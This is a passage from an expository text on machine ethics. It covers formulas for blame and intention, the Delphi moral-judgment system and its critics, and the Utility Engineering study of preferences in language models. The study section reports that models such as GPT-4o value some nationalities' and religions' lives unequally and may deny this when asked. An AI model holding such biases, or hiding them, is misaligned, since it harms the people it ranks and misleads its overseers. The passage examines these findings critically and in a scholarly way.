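Now suppose Bob could save Tom only by giving up his own life, and doesn't. Tom's death was certain if Bob did nothing and impossible if Bob sacrificed himself, so δ is 1. If the cost of Bob's life is 100, his degree of blame is about 0.01 when N is 101 and 0.9 when N is 1,000. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that the effect of cost is somewhat subjective. The choice of N determines how much Bob can be morally required to sacrifice, which is one of the main disputes between consequentialists and their critics.

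Someone also has to judge how much an agent ought to have known, because the formula accepts any probabilities. A drunk driver may sincerely believe he won't hit anyone, and a doctor may not know about a side effect because she didn't read the warning. In both cases, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would use the probabilities the person should have had.

Pre-emption is a problem here too. If Alice is 95% sure that Eve will rob Bob anyway, her robbery raises his chance of losing the clubs from 0.95 to 1, so her degree of blame is at most 0.05, and it is zero if she is certain. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this result for a similar case, in which Jones poisons Smith, but Black would have made Jones shoot Smith if he hadn't. They add that we can rarely be certain of such things, but 95% confidence is already enough to remove almost all of Alice's blame. They treat blame as one part of moral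 responsibility, along with causation and intention, so Alice could still be highly responsible for the loss, depending on how a designer combines the three.

Lindner and Bentzen's Kantian program took an agent's goals as an input. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner try to work out intentions from the agent's utility function. Roughly, someone intends to affect an outcome if they would have had no reason to act had that outcome been settled regardless of what they did. For example, Louis plants a bomb to kill his cousin Rufus, who is having lunch with Sibella. Louis would not plant the bomb if Rufus were going to die anyway, so he intends Rufus's death. He would still plant it if Sibella were going to die anyway, so he doesn't intend hers.

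This test fails if Louis wants both of them dead, because either death alone would be reason enough for the bomb. The full definition uses the smallest set of outcomes such that, if they were going to happen anyway, some other action would be at least as good. For Louis this set contains both deaths, so he intends both. The definition also requires the intended result to be the one the agent likes best among those they thought possible. Otherwise, it would imply that a surgeon intends a patient's death when a risky operation fails.

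The modeller has to choose which alternatives to compare an action with, and that choice can depend on a moral view. Suppose a man can save Tom and Jim but ruin his new shoes, save only George and keep the shoes clean, or do nothing. He values each life at 10, the shoes at 10.5 and avoiding the trouble of a rescue at 1. Saving Tom and Jim scores 8.5 and saving George scores 9, so he saves George. Compared with doing nothing, he intends only to save George. The modeller must also include saving Tom and Jim as an alternative for protecting his shoes to count as part of his intention under the definition. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest including it because society would regard it as the moral choice.

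The choice of variables also affects whether an outcome counts as intended. In a version of the trolley case called Loop, the side track rejoins the main one, so the trolley stops only because it hits the man on the side track. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, whoever pulls the lever intends to hit him but not to kill him. If one variable covers both, they intend to kill him, even if the programmer combined the two only to keep the model simple. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think one variable is right if the person can't imagine hitting the man without killing him. Two people who disagree about Loop can use the definition to find exactly where they differ, but they still have to settle the disagreement themselves.

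## Delphi and the standard of correctness

Anyone who defines harm by a formula still has to choose the default, the alternatives and the effects that count. A programmer can instead train a machine on actions that people have already judged. In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI, a research organisation in Seattle, put such a program, Delphi, online. Visitors typed in an action and got back a verdict such as "it's rude". Delphi was the first widely used automated moral judge and received more than four million queries within about a year.

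### Where the judgments came from

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes Delphi's training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, which has about 1.7 million entries. Almost 87% of them come from an earlier dataset, Social Chemistry. Its makers took everyday situations from the Dear Abby advice column, two Reddit forums and a set of short stories. Crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay, then wrote rules of thumb about these situations, for example that running a blender at 5 a.m. is rude.

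There are far fewer human judgments than entries because one rule of thumb can supply six: the action alone, the action with its situation, a question version of each, the rule itself, and a reversed rule that the program must learn to reject. Social Chemistry has only 292,000 rules.

The remaining entries include stories in which workers wrote one moral and one immoral action, and social media posts that annotators had marked as offensive or lewd. The researchers converted these marks into the verdict "bad". Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) say in the journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, that most of the judgments came from educated, white crowd workers in the United States.

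The researchers started from a language model with 11 billion parameters that already did well on common-sense questions. Delphi needed this knowledge because a verdict often depends on how the world works. For example, a program can't judge a dare to touch a live socket with a coin unless it has learned what electricity does. Training of this kind usually adjusts the parameters to minimise

loss = −Σ log p(jₙ | sₙ)

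Here sₙ is the nth description, jₙ is the judgment recorded for it, and p is the probability the model assigns to that judgment. An entry adds about 0.1 to the loss if p is 0.9, and about 2.3 if p is 0.1. The loss falls as the model assigns higher probabilities to the recorded judgments, whether or not those judgments are sound.

Delphi could handle many actions it had not seen in training. It rated killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong.

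### What the accuracy figure measured

Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi was 92.8% accurate on examples held back from training. They report 60.2% for GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, and 82.8% when it was given 30 examples. The journal version adds a figure of 79.5% for GPT-4 without examples.

Delphi's 92.8% is the average of two tests in which three crowd workers voted on whether its wording was plausible. The 60.2% for GPT-3 is the average of two other tests, in which a program compared category labels. The 82.8% is a fairer comparison because it comes from the same kind of vote as Delphi's score.

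Accuracy also depended on the number of categories. Most entries label an action good, bad or "discretionary", meaning up to the individual. Delphi matched 93.5% of these labels when the researchers merged "good" with "discretionary", but only 80.4% when they kept the three separate. A program that always gave the most common answer would have scored 66.1% with two categories and 40.6% with three.

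### What went wrong in public

Within days of the launch, visitors had drawn racist, sexist and pro-genocide verdicts from Delphi, according to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*. The institute added a disclaimer, and then terms that visitors had to accept before asking anything. Small changes of wording were often enough to reverse a verdict:

| Action | Verdict | Changed wording | Verdict |
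|---|---|---|---|
| Practising drums at 12:15 p.m. | okay | at 12:30 p.m. | rude |
| Torturing a cat in secret | cruel | if others don't see it | okay |
| Performing genocide | wrong | if it creates jobs | okay |
| Becoming a robot | bad | becoming a cyborg | acceptable |

The last pair comes from Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?*, and the others come from Jiang and colleagues. People with very different moral views can agree that something has gone wrong in the first three rows, because the new wording makes no moral difference, or far too little to justify a different verdict.

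Other cases are harder to mark as right or wrong. Discover Magazine's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* reports that Delphi struggled with illegal acts. Delphi's developers said that being in a hurry should never excuse running a red light. But people may accept running a red light in an emergency, or stealing to feed hungry children. We have to decide what the right answer is before we can count Delphi's verdicts on these acts as errors.

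In one test, the developers judged Delphi against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights instead of crowd workers' judgments. They combined 38 rights from the declaration with 213 social groups and counted every denial of a right as an error. Delphi denied the right in 1.3% of these combinations, and in 6% of those involving groups defined by wealth or class. When the developers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the overall rate fell to 0.2%. Some of the denials may reflect ambiguity in the original wording, since "Poor people have the right to own property" can be read as a description of current conditions or as a moral claim. After more training on 78,131 queries from the public site, with corrections by crowd workers, the rate for the original wording fell to about 0.7%.

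The journal version also describes a hybrid that adds explicit rules:

1. Split an action such as "mass genocide for greater good" into parts, rephrase it, and get Delphi's verdict on each version.
2. Apply rules based on ten principles from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill".
3. Mark the verdicts that contradict one another, then search for a set that keeps as much total weight as possible with few contradictions.
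4. Take a majority vote among the verdicts that remain.

Delphi on its own rated the genocide as neutral, while the hybrid rated it as negative. The hybrid was 3.7% more accurate on difficult queries from the public and 2.0% less accurate on the Norm Bank. Majorities of crowd workers also decided which answers counted as correct for the difficult queries, so the rules helped the machine match a crowd but did not test whether the crowd was right.

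### The ETHICS dataset and what came next

Some of Delphi's training data came from ETHICS, a dataset that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues presented in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2021). It has separate parts for justice, duties, virtues, utilitarianism and everyday morality. The everyday part uses clear-cut scenarios and leaves out disputes such as mercy killing and capital punishment, so a high score on it shows little about how well a model judges the cases in which people most want help.

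The utilitarian part comes closest to a moral equation. Crowd workers ranked scenarios by how pleasant they would be for the person in them, and the researchers trained a model to give each scenario s a score U(s) that fits this rule:

probability that s₁ ranks above s₂ = 1 / (1 + e^−(U(s₁) − U(s₂)))

If the scores are 3 and 1, the probability is 0.88. This is the kidney survey's rule with each weight w written as e^U, so the scores again measure how consistent the rankings are, not how much more pleasant one scenario is. The function also scores only one person's experience, so a burglar's pleasant evening could score higher than an honest person's dull one. A utilitarian would still have to subtract the victim's loss.

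Jiang and colleagues tested how much Delphi's training helped with ETHICS by giving several models 100 examples of each task. Delphi ranked 84.9% of the utilitarian pairs correctly, and the general language model it was built on ranked 82.8%. On the duties task, where a model gets credit only if it answers a whole group of related questions correctly, Delphi scored 49.6% and the general model 16.9%. Learning what people call wrong helped a lot with duties but hardly at all with ranking the utilitarian pairs by pleasantness, which seems to depend mostly on everyday knowledge.

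Both projects are now historical. People take moral questions to general-purpose language models, which answer them without a separate morality program. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) treats moral judgment as one of many behaviours of such models, along with politeness and strategic play. Researchers have tested current models on moral questions, but these tests also need right answers to compare the models' answers with.

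### Predicting a verdict and giving one

The best-known criticism of Delphi concerns that comparison. Talat, Blix and colleagues replied to the first version of the Delphi paper within weeks in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), and extended the argument to ETHICS in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022). They point out that a model trained this way can at best reproduce what a particular population would have answered at a particular time.

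They also doubt that all of Delphi's answers are moral judgments. Delphi rated drinking soy milk with a soy allergy as "bad", which is sensible medical advice. It answered "you shouldn't" to drinking coffee if you're Mormon, which is a religious rule. The developers included all kinds of social judgment because some psychologists doubt that moral norms can be separated from social conventions. But an accuracy figure that combines different kinds of judgment doesn't show how good Delphi is at any one kind.

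Talat and colleagues' main objection is about two claims that are easy to confuse:

- Most American crowd workers would call this wrong.
- This is wrong.

An accurate description of moral opinion can be wrong as a claim about how people ought to behave. In much of the world, most people once accepted smoking in enclosed spaces. A program trained on their answers could have rated smoking beside a baby as okay, which would have been a correct prediction of those answers but bad advice. Talat and colleagues argue that Delphi made claims about how people ought to behave, because anyone who calls an action wrong is making such a claim. They also note that its developers described the data as a moral textbook for machines, which a program that only describes opinion would not need.

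Jiang and colleagues respond in a revised version of their paper by comparing Delphi with the World Values Survey, which has reported people's moral views since 1981 without endorsing them. Showing that everyone should follow the most common opinion would take a further argument, which they say they do not give. They also say they do not want people to use Delphi for real decisions. The journal version describes Delphi more narrowly, as a system that predicts the moral judgments of participants in the United States.

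This is a good defence of the research but a weaker one of the website. A survey report includes who answered and how many agreed. Delphi returned "it's wrong" with no population or percentage, and a reader would naturally take that as a verdict. The developers could have fixed most of this problem by having Delphi return something like "about 70% of American crowd workers would call this rude".

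Talat and colleagues also object to mixing conflicting opinions, since a consistent moral view can't contain them all. Jiang and colleagues reply that philosophers often start from conflicting intuitions and work towards consistent principles, as scientists do with conflicting data. They are right about this, but they admit that Delphi doesn't resolve conflicts this way. Majority votes don't either, because the majority's answers can conflict even when each person's answers are consistent. Suppose three people consider whether fish feel pain, whether it is wrong to hook an animal for fun if it feels pain, and whether fishing for fun is wrong. One answers yes to all three. Another rejects only the principle, and a third rejects only the claim about fish, so both can consistently answer no to the last question. The majority then accepts that fish feel pain and accepts the principle, but denies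 that fishing for fun is wrong.

Talat and colleagues conclude that such programs are "unsafe at any accuracy". If a system turns thousands of people's answers into new verdicts, no one in particular is responsible for those verdicts, and the person affected has nobody to argue with. Talat and colleagues would prefer safety features that involve no moral reasoning, like seat belts. This works for many dangers, but a program that allocates kidneys has to choose between people, so somebody has to decide what it should count as a good choice.

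### Majority opinion and expert judgment

Majority opinion is the easiest standard to apply because researchers can collect it. Delphi's developers also value it because it makes them depend less on their own moral views. But they still had to decide whom to ask, which categories to offer, and when to use the Declaration of Human Rights instead.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that if moral truths exist, averaging many people's judgments may approach them, as averaging many guesses approaches the number of marbles in a jar. Talat and colleagues had already discussed a similar case, a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the average came very close. They call it a category error to treat morality this way, since nothing can settle a moral question the way scales settle the weight of an ox.

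Even if moral questions have right answers, averaging people's judgments works only under certain conditions. Suppose 101 people answer a yes-or-no question independently and each has a 60% chance of being right. The majority is then right about 98% of the time, but that falls to about 2% if each person has only a 40% chance. People share prejudices, so averaging doesn't cancel them out. Talat and colleagues give the example of discrimination against Roma people, which majorities support in parts of Europe.

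A machine's moral judgments can therefore get worse as it agrees with the majority more often. Suppose it matches the majority on 93 of 100 yes-or-no questions, and the majority is right on 90. The machine is right on 97 questions if all seven disagreements are on questions the majority gets wrong, and on 83 if none are. In the first case, further training to match the majority could raise the machine's accuracy measured against the majority from 93% to 100% while lowering its moral accuracy from 97% to 90%.

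An alternative is to ask better judges. Jiang and colleagues trace their method to John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 to find moral principles by studying judgments about cases. Rawls wanted only the judgments of competent judges, who are reasonable, well informed and able to sympathise with the people involved, and only those they made calmly and with nothing to gain. The Norm Bank doesn't filter judgments this way. Rawls later added that we should also use principles of justice to correct the judgments, a method he called reflective equilibrium. The hybrid version of Delphi is a small step towards it.

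MedEthEx and GenEth used ethicists' judgments as the standard of correctness. Experts can notice considerations that others miss and give reasons that others can check. But we normally identify experts by their results, such as a doctor's patients recovering more often. Ethicists have no similar record, so choosing the panel already involves a view about ethics. Ethicists also disagree about cases like Transplant, and a panel of consequentialists would mark a machine differently from a panel of deontologists.

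Expertise in one subject doesn't carry over to another either. In the first version of their paper, three of Delphi's developers marked the outputs they thought approximately correct, including an answer that pregnant women shouldn't drink coffee. The main American association of obstetricians, however, accepts moderate amounts.

### What people would judge on reflection

A third standard is what people would judge if they were better informed and had thought more carefully. Its best-known version is coherent extrapolated volition, which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 as a goal for an advanced AI. The machine would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had matured further together and were more like the people they wish they were. It would act only where the resulting wishes agree.

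Yudkowsky's simplest example is someone who wants a diamond and picks box A, when the diamond is in box B. If we want to help, we should hand over box B. The same idea can correct a moral judgment. Thurgood Marshall, for example, thought Americans would stop supporting the death penalty if they knew more about it. This standard explains how a majority could be mistaken about Roma people, because it might lose much of its hostility if it had accurate information and spent some time in their position.

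It might not always work that way, because the result can depend on the order in which a person hears the arguments. Someone who hears the case for animals before the case for farmers may settle on a different view from someone who hears the case for farmers first, even though both end up with the same information. An informed and consistent person may also still hold cruel values. The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined an ideally coherent Caligula, who aims only to make others suffer and makes no mistake of fact or logic. We could require the idealised judge to be compassionate as well, but then we would be using a moral judgment to define the standard.

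June Ku tried to specify a standard of this kind in full. *MetaEthical.AI* (2019) gives it as computer code and assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world, including every relevant brain. In outline, the program does the following:

1. For each brain, find a decision procedure that matches the brain's causal structure, summarises its behaviour compactly, and makes the person as rational as the evidence allows.
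2. Work out what the person's beliefs and values are about, starting from sensory experience.
3. Find the standards the person uses to decide what to value, as well as what to do.
4. Work out what those standards imply, and treat the result as what the person should value.

Suppose a man's strongest desire is to take revenge on his brother, but when he thinks about his aims, he rejects any that he formed in anger. A program that followed only his strongest desire would help him take revenge. Ku's program would find the standard he uses to judge his desires and conclude from it that he shouldn't want revenge.

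This goes further than Oesterheld's formula, which infers what a pattern wants but not whether it has reason to want it. Ku also replaces the vague instruction to imagine somebody "more reflective" with standards the person already has. But nobody can run the program, because of the two assumptions. It also relies on a particular account of what moral words mean, and cruelty would still meet the standards of a coherent Caligula. Different people's results must then be combined, which raises the problem of weights again.

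### Why a moral verdict is unlike an ordinary label

When a program labels a scan as showing a tumour, a biopsy can later show whether the label was right. There is no such test for a moral label. Two people can agree on every fact about an action, including its effects and what everyone thinks of it, and still disagree about whether it is wrong.

Another difference, which Jacob Sparks draws in the AI Impacts essay *Machines and Moral Judgment*, is that moral judgments also motivate the people who make them. The program can apply the label "tumour" without caring about the patient, but we expect someone who sincerely judges cruelty wrong to have some motive to avoid it. On this account, Delphi predicted moral judgments without making any, because its labels came with no motive. This matters less if a machine only advises people, because they can supply the motive.

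Philosophers disagree about what could make a moral judgment correct:

- Moral realism: some moral claims are true whether or not anybody accepts them.
- Moral relativism: moral claims are true or false only relative to the standards of a person or society.
- Expressivism: moral claims express an attitude, such as disapproval, instead of describing a fact.

A moral realist can say that discrimination against Roma people is wrong even where everyone supports it, and that a machine trained on the supporters' answers has learned something false. But the realist still has to explain how anyone can find out which moral claims are true.

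A relativist thinks the question is incomplete until someone specifies whose standards apply. This is plausible for manners. Delphi rated greeting people with a kiss on the cheek as normal in France and rude in Vietnam, and both verdicts can be right. But if the standard is whatever most people in a society accept, discrimination is right wherever it is popular, and a local reformer who calls it wrong is mistaken. A relativist can avoid this by using the standards people would hold on reflection, as Ku does.

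An expressivist can call a machine's moral verdict mistaken, even though expressivism treats moral claims as something like "boo", which is neither true nor false. Modern expressivists such as Simon Blackburn say that calling a moral claim true is a way of endorsing it, and that admitting we might be wrong means admitting we might change our attitude if we were better informed or more sympathetic. An expressivist who calls the machine's verdict mistaken is therefore taking a moral position of their own.

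J. L. Mackie defended error theory, the view that moral claims are meant to describe objective values but no such values exist, so every verdict of "wrong" is false. Under this theory, a machine could still truthfully report which actions fit somebody's values.

### Whether an automated judge presupposes moral realism

Building an automated moral judge can seem to commit someone to moral realism. The judge is supposed to return correct verdicts, and a verdict seems correct only if it matches a moral fact that doesn't depend on us.

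A verdict can still be correct without such a fact. A spellchecker can be right or wrong even though people made up the rules of spelling. Likewise, a machine can be right or wrong when it predicts majority opinion, applies a hospital's rules or works out what Ku's standard implies. Jiang and colleagues similarly say that their method suits both moral realists and anti-realists.

But a moral verdict is usually meant to apply more widely than a spellchecker's correction. An American who writes "color" hasn't made a mistake, whereas someone who calls torture wrong normally means that it is wrong even for people who approve of it. To give a machine's verdicts this authority, its builder has to defend the standard as well as apply it. A realist would argue that the standard matches the moral facts, but this stronger claim doesn't require realism, because an expressivist can hold everyone to the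 standard without believing in such facts.

Talat and colleagues deny that moral questions have a single answer that anyone can verify empirically, but they also call discrimination against Roma people unethical despite its popularity. These positions are compatible, because a claim can be right without an experiment to confirm it. But if critics can call a majority wrong, a machine's verdict can in principle be better than the majority's.

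Even if moral realism is true, nobody has a list of moral facts to train a machine on, so a programmer would still have to use the judgments of crowds, experts or idealised people as evidence.

The theories have different implications for a programmer when well-informed people continue to disagree. Suppose surgeons in two countries have the same evidence and have thought carefully, but one group counts past drinking against a patient who needs a liver and the other doesn't. A realist will normally think that at least one group is mistaken, so the machine should give one answer and report how uncertain that answer is. A relativist will want the machine to ask which country's standards to use. An expressivist will say that whoever programs an answer is taking a side and should be prepared to defend it to the patients.

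## Utility functions found in language models

Delphi's developers trained it to give moral verdicts. A general-purpose language model may already rank states of the world as a by-product of learning from text. If so, a programmer could extract the ranking by asking the model enough questions. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried this with 23 language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, in *Utility Engineering*, and found that a utility function fitted the larger models' answers well. In the function fitted to GPT-4o, some people's lives also seemed to have about a tenth of the weight of other people's, though critics dispute what that figure means.

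### Asking for a preference

The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes. Some are personal, such as "You receive a kayak", and others affect the whole world, such as a 10% fall in global poverty or an asteroid strike that devastates the Earth. They showed a model two descriptions at a time, labelled A and B, and told it that both "describe observations about the state of the world". They then asked which state it would prefer and told it to answer only "A" or "B".

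Language models sometimes favour one answer letter, such as "A", regardless of which outcome it stands for. To correct for this, the researchers asked each question ten times in one order and ten times with the options swapped, then counted how often the model chose each outcome across the 20 answers. A model that always answers "A" therefore counts as choosing each outcome half the time.

They turned these counts into utilities with a Thurstonian model, which assumes that the value of an outcome varies a little each time someone considers it. Each outcome o has an average utility μ(o) and a variance σ²(o), which measures how much its utility fluctuates. The formula for a choice is

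P(x preferred to y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] )

Φ(z) is the probability that a random draw from the standard bell curve falls below z. Suppose x has an average utility of 1.0 and y has 0.2, with variances of 0.36 and 0.64. The top of the fraction is 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8, and the bottom is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1. Φ(0.8) is about 0.79, so the model should choose x in about 16 of 20 answers. If the averages were equal, it should choose x in about 10 of 20, because Φ(0) is 0.5.

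A computer searches for the averages and variances that best match the answers. The 500 outcomes make 124,750 possible pairs, and the researchers asked about 8,965 of them. They favoured pairs whose two outcomes looked close in value, and outcomes they had compared least often.

As with the kidney weights, these utilities measure how consistently the model chooses one option over another, not how much better that option is. When the model always picks the same option from a pair, comparisons with outcomes in between help, but the scale's unit still comes from how much the answers vary.

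### How well the answers fit

A utility function requires a transitive ranking, so Mazeika and colleagues looked for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Cycles became rarer as models became more capable, and they report a rate below 1% for the largest models. Their figure for GPT-4o in the later conference version of *Utility Engineering* works out to about 2.5%, still far below the roughly 33% for a program that answers at random.

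The researchers also tested the fitted utilities on pairs of outcomes they had held back. For GPT-4o, the utilities predicted the preferred outcome 92% of the time, compared with about 50% for the random program. The fit was generally better in more capable models. This suggests that the models' answers reflect a common standard, because answers given without one would not fit on a single scale.

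The researchers also tested lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. In larger models, the utility of a lottery was closer to the average utility of its prizes, as the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms require. Critics replied that models' answers change with the wording of a question, and that it is easy to construct questions on which models violate both transitivity and independence. Both sides can be right, since a function may predict most answers to one kind of question and fail on questions designed to break it.

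Finally, Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire at a particular museum. They had already measured each model's utilities for saving the paintings. The largest models named the highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. The researchers concluded that models increasingly use their utilities to guide decisions. Critics answered that no painting was in danger and that the models could probably tell. In their view, the experiment showed that two ways of asking about a preference usually give the same answer, which is weaker evidence about how models decide than a choice with consequences would be.

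### From utilities to exchange rates

To compare the value of different people's lives, the researchers used outcomes in which some number of people from a given country are saved from a terminal illness. They measured the utility of each number, then fitted a curve for each country:

U(N) = a ln N + b

N is the number of people saved, ln is the natural logarithm, and a and b are numbers that the fit supplies. An exchange rate between two countries is the number of lives in one that has the same utility as a given number in the other. Since ln 1 is 0, one Japanese life has a utility of b for Japan. If a is the same for both countries, the number of American lives with that utility is

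N = e^((b for Japan − b for the United States) / a)

The table shows the result when a is 0.5.

| Difference in b | American lives equal to one Japanese life |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.35 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 |
| 1.15 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 20 |

Mazeika and colleagues report that roughly ten American lives had the same utility for GPT-4o as one Japanese life, and roughly ten Christian lives the same utility as one atheist life. They add that the model may deny valuing people differently when asked directly.

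The table also shows that small errors in the fitted utilities can produce large errors in the exchange rate, even if the order of the countries is right. The researchers' utilities run from about −3 to 3, so a difference of 1.15 is moderate, but the exponential turns it into a ratio of ten to one. A further 0.35 doubles that ratio.

If two countries have different values of a, the exchange rate also depends on the number of lives. Suppose Japan has a = 1 and b = 2.3, while the United States has a = 0.8 and b = 0. One Japanese life then equals about 18 American lives, but 100 Japanese lives equal about 5,600, or 56 per Japanese life. A single ratio can only be an average of these different rates.

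The curve would make a strange moral equation even if it weighted everyone's life equally. Going from 1 life saved to 10 adds as much utility as going from 10 to 100. A machine that maximised its expected value would be indifferent between saving 10 people for certain and tossing a coin to save either 1 or 100, although the coin toss saves about 50 people on average.

### News or a choice

The researchers asked GPT-4o to compare two descriptions and answer with one letter. They concluded that it is "willing to trade off" ten American lives for one Japanese life, which suggests that it would do so if it had the power. For example, it might recommend a military plan that sacrificed nine Americans to save one Japanese person, or tolerate ten times as many deaths in an American factory as in a Japanese one. Critics pointed out that the researchers had not tested any behavior of this kind.

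The models' answers may also rank pieces of news, because the question describes each option as an "observation". Someone can prefer one piece of news to another without thinking that either event prevents the other. For example, news that doctors cured someone of malaria in Nigeria, where the disease is common, is simply good. News that they cured someone who caught malaria in the United States also suggests that the disease may be spreading there. You could prefer the first report while valuing the two patients equally.

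Mazeika replied that the team had deliberately asked about states of the world relative to what the model already expected. But Mazeika thought the malaria example didn't apply, because terminal illness exists everywhere, so learning that some people in a country are terminally ill tells us nothing new. The team had also tried adding that the patients "would otherwise die", to rule out differences in health care, and the utilities barely changed.

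This answers part of the criticism, and a limitation the team reports illustrates the rest. In the conference version, Mazeika and colleagues note that a model which believes cancer has already been cured may assign a low utility to the news that it has been. The low score would reflect the model's beliefs, not a low value placed on curing cancer. A moral equation is supposed to score the outcome itself, so its designer would have to separate how much an outcome is worth from how surprising it is.

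One critic reworded the options to make it much clearer that saving one group meant losing the other. In the original form, a model might choose between saving 600 Christians and saving 500 Muslims. In the new form, the first option also said that the 500 Muslims die, and the second that the 600 Christians die. With the new wording, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini showed much weaker preferences between nationalities and between religions, though the rates still weren't exactly equal.

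Mazeika agreed that the team should have been clearer about whether the options excluded each other, but argued that different utilities are unsurprising because the new wording describes different states. This reply supports the original measurements more than the headline "ten American lives for one Japanese life". If the headline means that the machine would give up ten people to save one, the wording that spells out the deaths tests it more directly, and that wording gave a much smaller gap.

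Mazeika and colleagues checked whether their results depended on wording. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, changed the labels, and put questions in the middle of long programming tasks. The utilities from the different versions were highly correlated. But a correlation across many outcomes can stay high while an exchange rate changes a lot. For example, a model may always rank a child's life far above a kayak, while the utility gap between two nationalities falls from 1.15 to 0.35 and the exchange rate falls from ten to two.

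The same critic doubted another finding, that GPT-4o values its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. The outcomes in that test gave years of healthy life to various individuals, including "you". When the critic tried some of these outcomes on GPT-4o mini, years given to "you" were worth much less if a note said that "you" meant an AI assistant. The model may have been treating "you" as a human, in which case its answers are poor evidence of selfishness.

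### Order effects and indifference

Even large models sometimes choose the same letter after the two options are swapped. Some readers took this as a sign that the models have no real preferences and that averaging over both orders hides that lack.

Mazeika and colleagues reply that a model forced to choose may express indifference by picking the same letter each time. When they offered GPT-4o $3,000 or a car, it answered "A" whichever was listed first. It chose the money in both orders when they raised the amount to $10,000, and the car in both orders when they lowered it to $1,000. If it always picked A regardless of the options, changing the amount would have made no difference. Across many models, the utilities also predicted answers better when the researchers averaged over the two orders.

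This is good evidence that order effects do not make the answers meaningless. It doesn't show that the model considers the two options equally good, because it might have no settled ranking of them. The opening section's example of literacy and longer life raised the same possibility for people. One way to tell the difference is to improve one option slightly. Someone who is exactly indifferent between $3,000 and a car should take $3,100 over the car, but someone who can't compare them may still be unable to choose. The example goes straight from $3,000 to $10,000, where GPT-4o changed its answer, so it doesn't test a small improvement.

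A forced choice can't establish that a model's ranking is complete. The researchers treat confident answers as a sign of completeness, and larger models do answer more confidently. But the method gives every pair a number whether or not the model has a view. The Moral Machine's forced choices had the same problem.

### Reasoning and newer models

The models in these tests answered without reasoning first. Mazeika later said that when models reason before answering, the exchange rates move much closer to one, and compared the two sets of results to people's quick reactions and considered judgments. The team planned to add these results to the paper, but the conference version does not include them, so readers cannot use it to check how large the effect was or which models showed it.

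If the effect holds up, the choice of procedure matters as much as the choice of model. An automated judge that allocates medicine would produce one ranking if its designers asked for an instant answer and another if they let it reason first. Most people would trust the reasoned ranking more, and many current models reason by default, but some commentators expected hospitals and armies to use quick answers when time is short. A reasoned answer also isn't necessarily more honest. A model may have learned to treat nationalities equally when discussing them but still treat them unequally in decisions where nationality isn't the obvious subject.

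In October 2025 a follow-up applied the method to newer models and more kinds of people. It again found unequal rates, although Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, came much closer to equality. Models also gave very different values to "undocumented immigrants" and "illegal aliens", which is hard to explain as a judgment about people because both phrases refer to the same group. The models may have picked up the tone in which writers use each phrase.

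Relabeling people doesn't change the world state, so a function that gives the same people two different scores is scoring the descriptions, not the state. Designers could test for this by describing each state in several ways and checking that the score stays the same. They could also average the scores across descriptions, but they would have to choose which descriptions to include, and a list with more hostile terms would produce a lower score.

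### Whether the preferences drive behaviour

A later experiment tested whether language models work harder for things they value more, as people usually do. The researchers first measured the preferences of seven recent models by forced choice. They again found coherent rankings with some of the same biases, such as valuing atheists and Muslims more than Christians.

The researchers then gave the models four writing tasks: persuasive essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. Each task was a competition, and the researchers told the model what outcome would follow if its entry won. The outcome came from either the top third or the bottom third of that model's own ranking. A panel of three language models compared the entries, and the researchers counted only unanimous decisions.

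None of the seven models reliably wrote better on any task when the outcome was one it had ranked higher. A larger gap in utility didn't help, and the models wrote no better to save 1,000 lives than when the prompt mentioned no outcome. They could write better, because they improved when the researchers told them to try harder. They could also respond to an outcome, because they wrote worse when winning would fund something plainly harmful, such as a weapon aimed at an ethnic group.

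The models may have realised that the prizes were imaginary. The researchers replied that the harmful prizes were also imaginary but still had an effect, and that the models' written reasoning rarely showed suspicion. Another possibility is that developers train assistants to work equally well for any acceptable purpose. A model might then write no better for a preferred outcome but still favour it when choosing directly between two outcomes, such as who receives a kidney.

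The experiment therefore gives a reason not to call these rankings goals, at least in the models and tasks it covered. This result matters less for an automated moral judge, which doesn't need to pursue the outcomes it ranks highly.

### A coherent ranking and a correct one

Every test of coherence in *Utility Engineering* would give the same result for GPT-4o and for a model whose utilities all had the opposite sign. The reversed utilities rank an asteroid strike above a fall in poverty, and losing a life above saving it. In the formula for a choice, μ(x) − μ(y) changes sign while the variances stay the same, so a probability of 0.79 becomes 0.21. A model that answered this way would have as many cycles as GPT-4o, and the reversed utilities would predict its answers as well as the original utilities predict GPT-4o's.

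An ordering can be coherent without being morally right. Valuing one Japanese person as much as ten Americans is as coherent as valuing them equally. The ideally consistent Caligula from the previous section would also have coherent preferences.

Incoherence can still reveal a mistake. If "better than" is transitive, a model whose judgments form a cycle must be wrong about at least one of the pairs, though the cycle doesn't show which. A model can also remove all its cycles and become less accurate, for example by giving up a sound judgment that conflicted with two prejudices.

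The researchers asked which state the model would prefer, not which was morally better, and people prefer many things that they wouldn't call morally better. The list of outcomes mixes poverty and asteroids with kayaks and job offers. Mazeika and colleagues say they use "utility" in the technical sense of decision theory and not as a claim about utilitarian ethics. They add that absolute prohibitions fit badly into such a function, and that utilities do not give a complete account of value.

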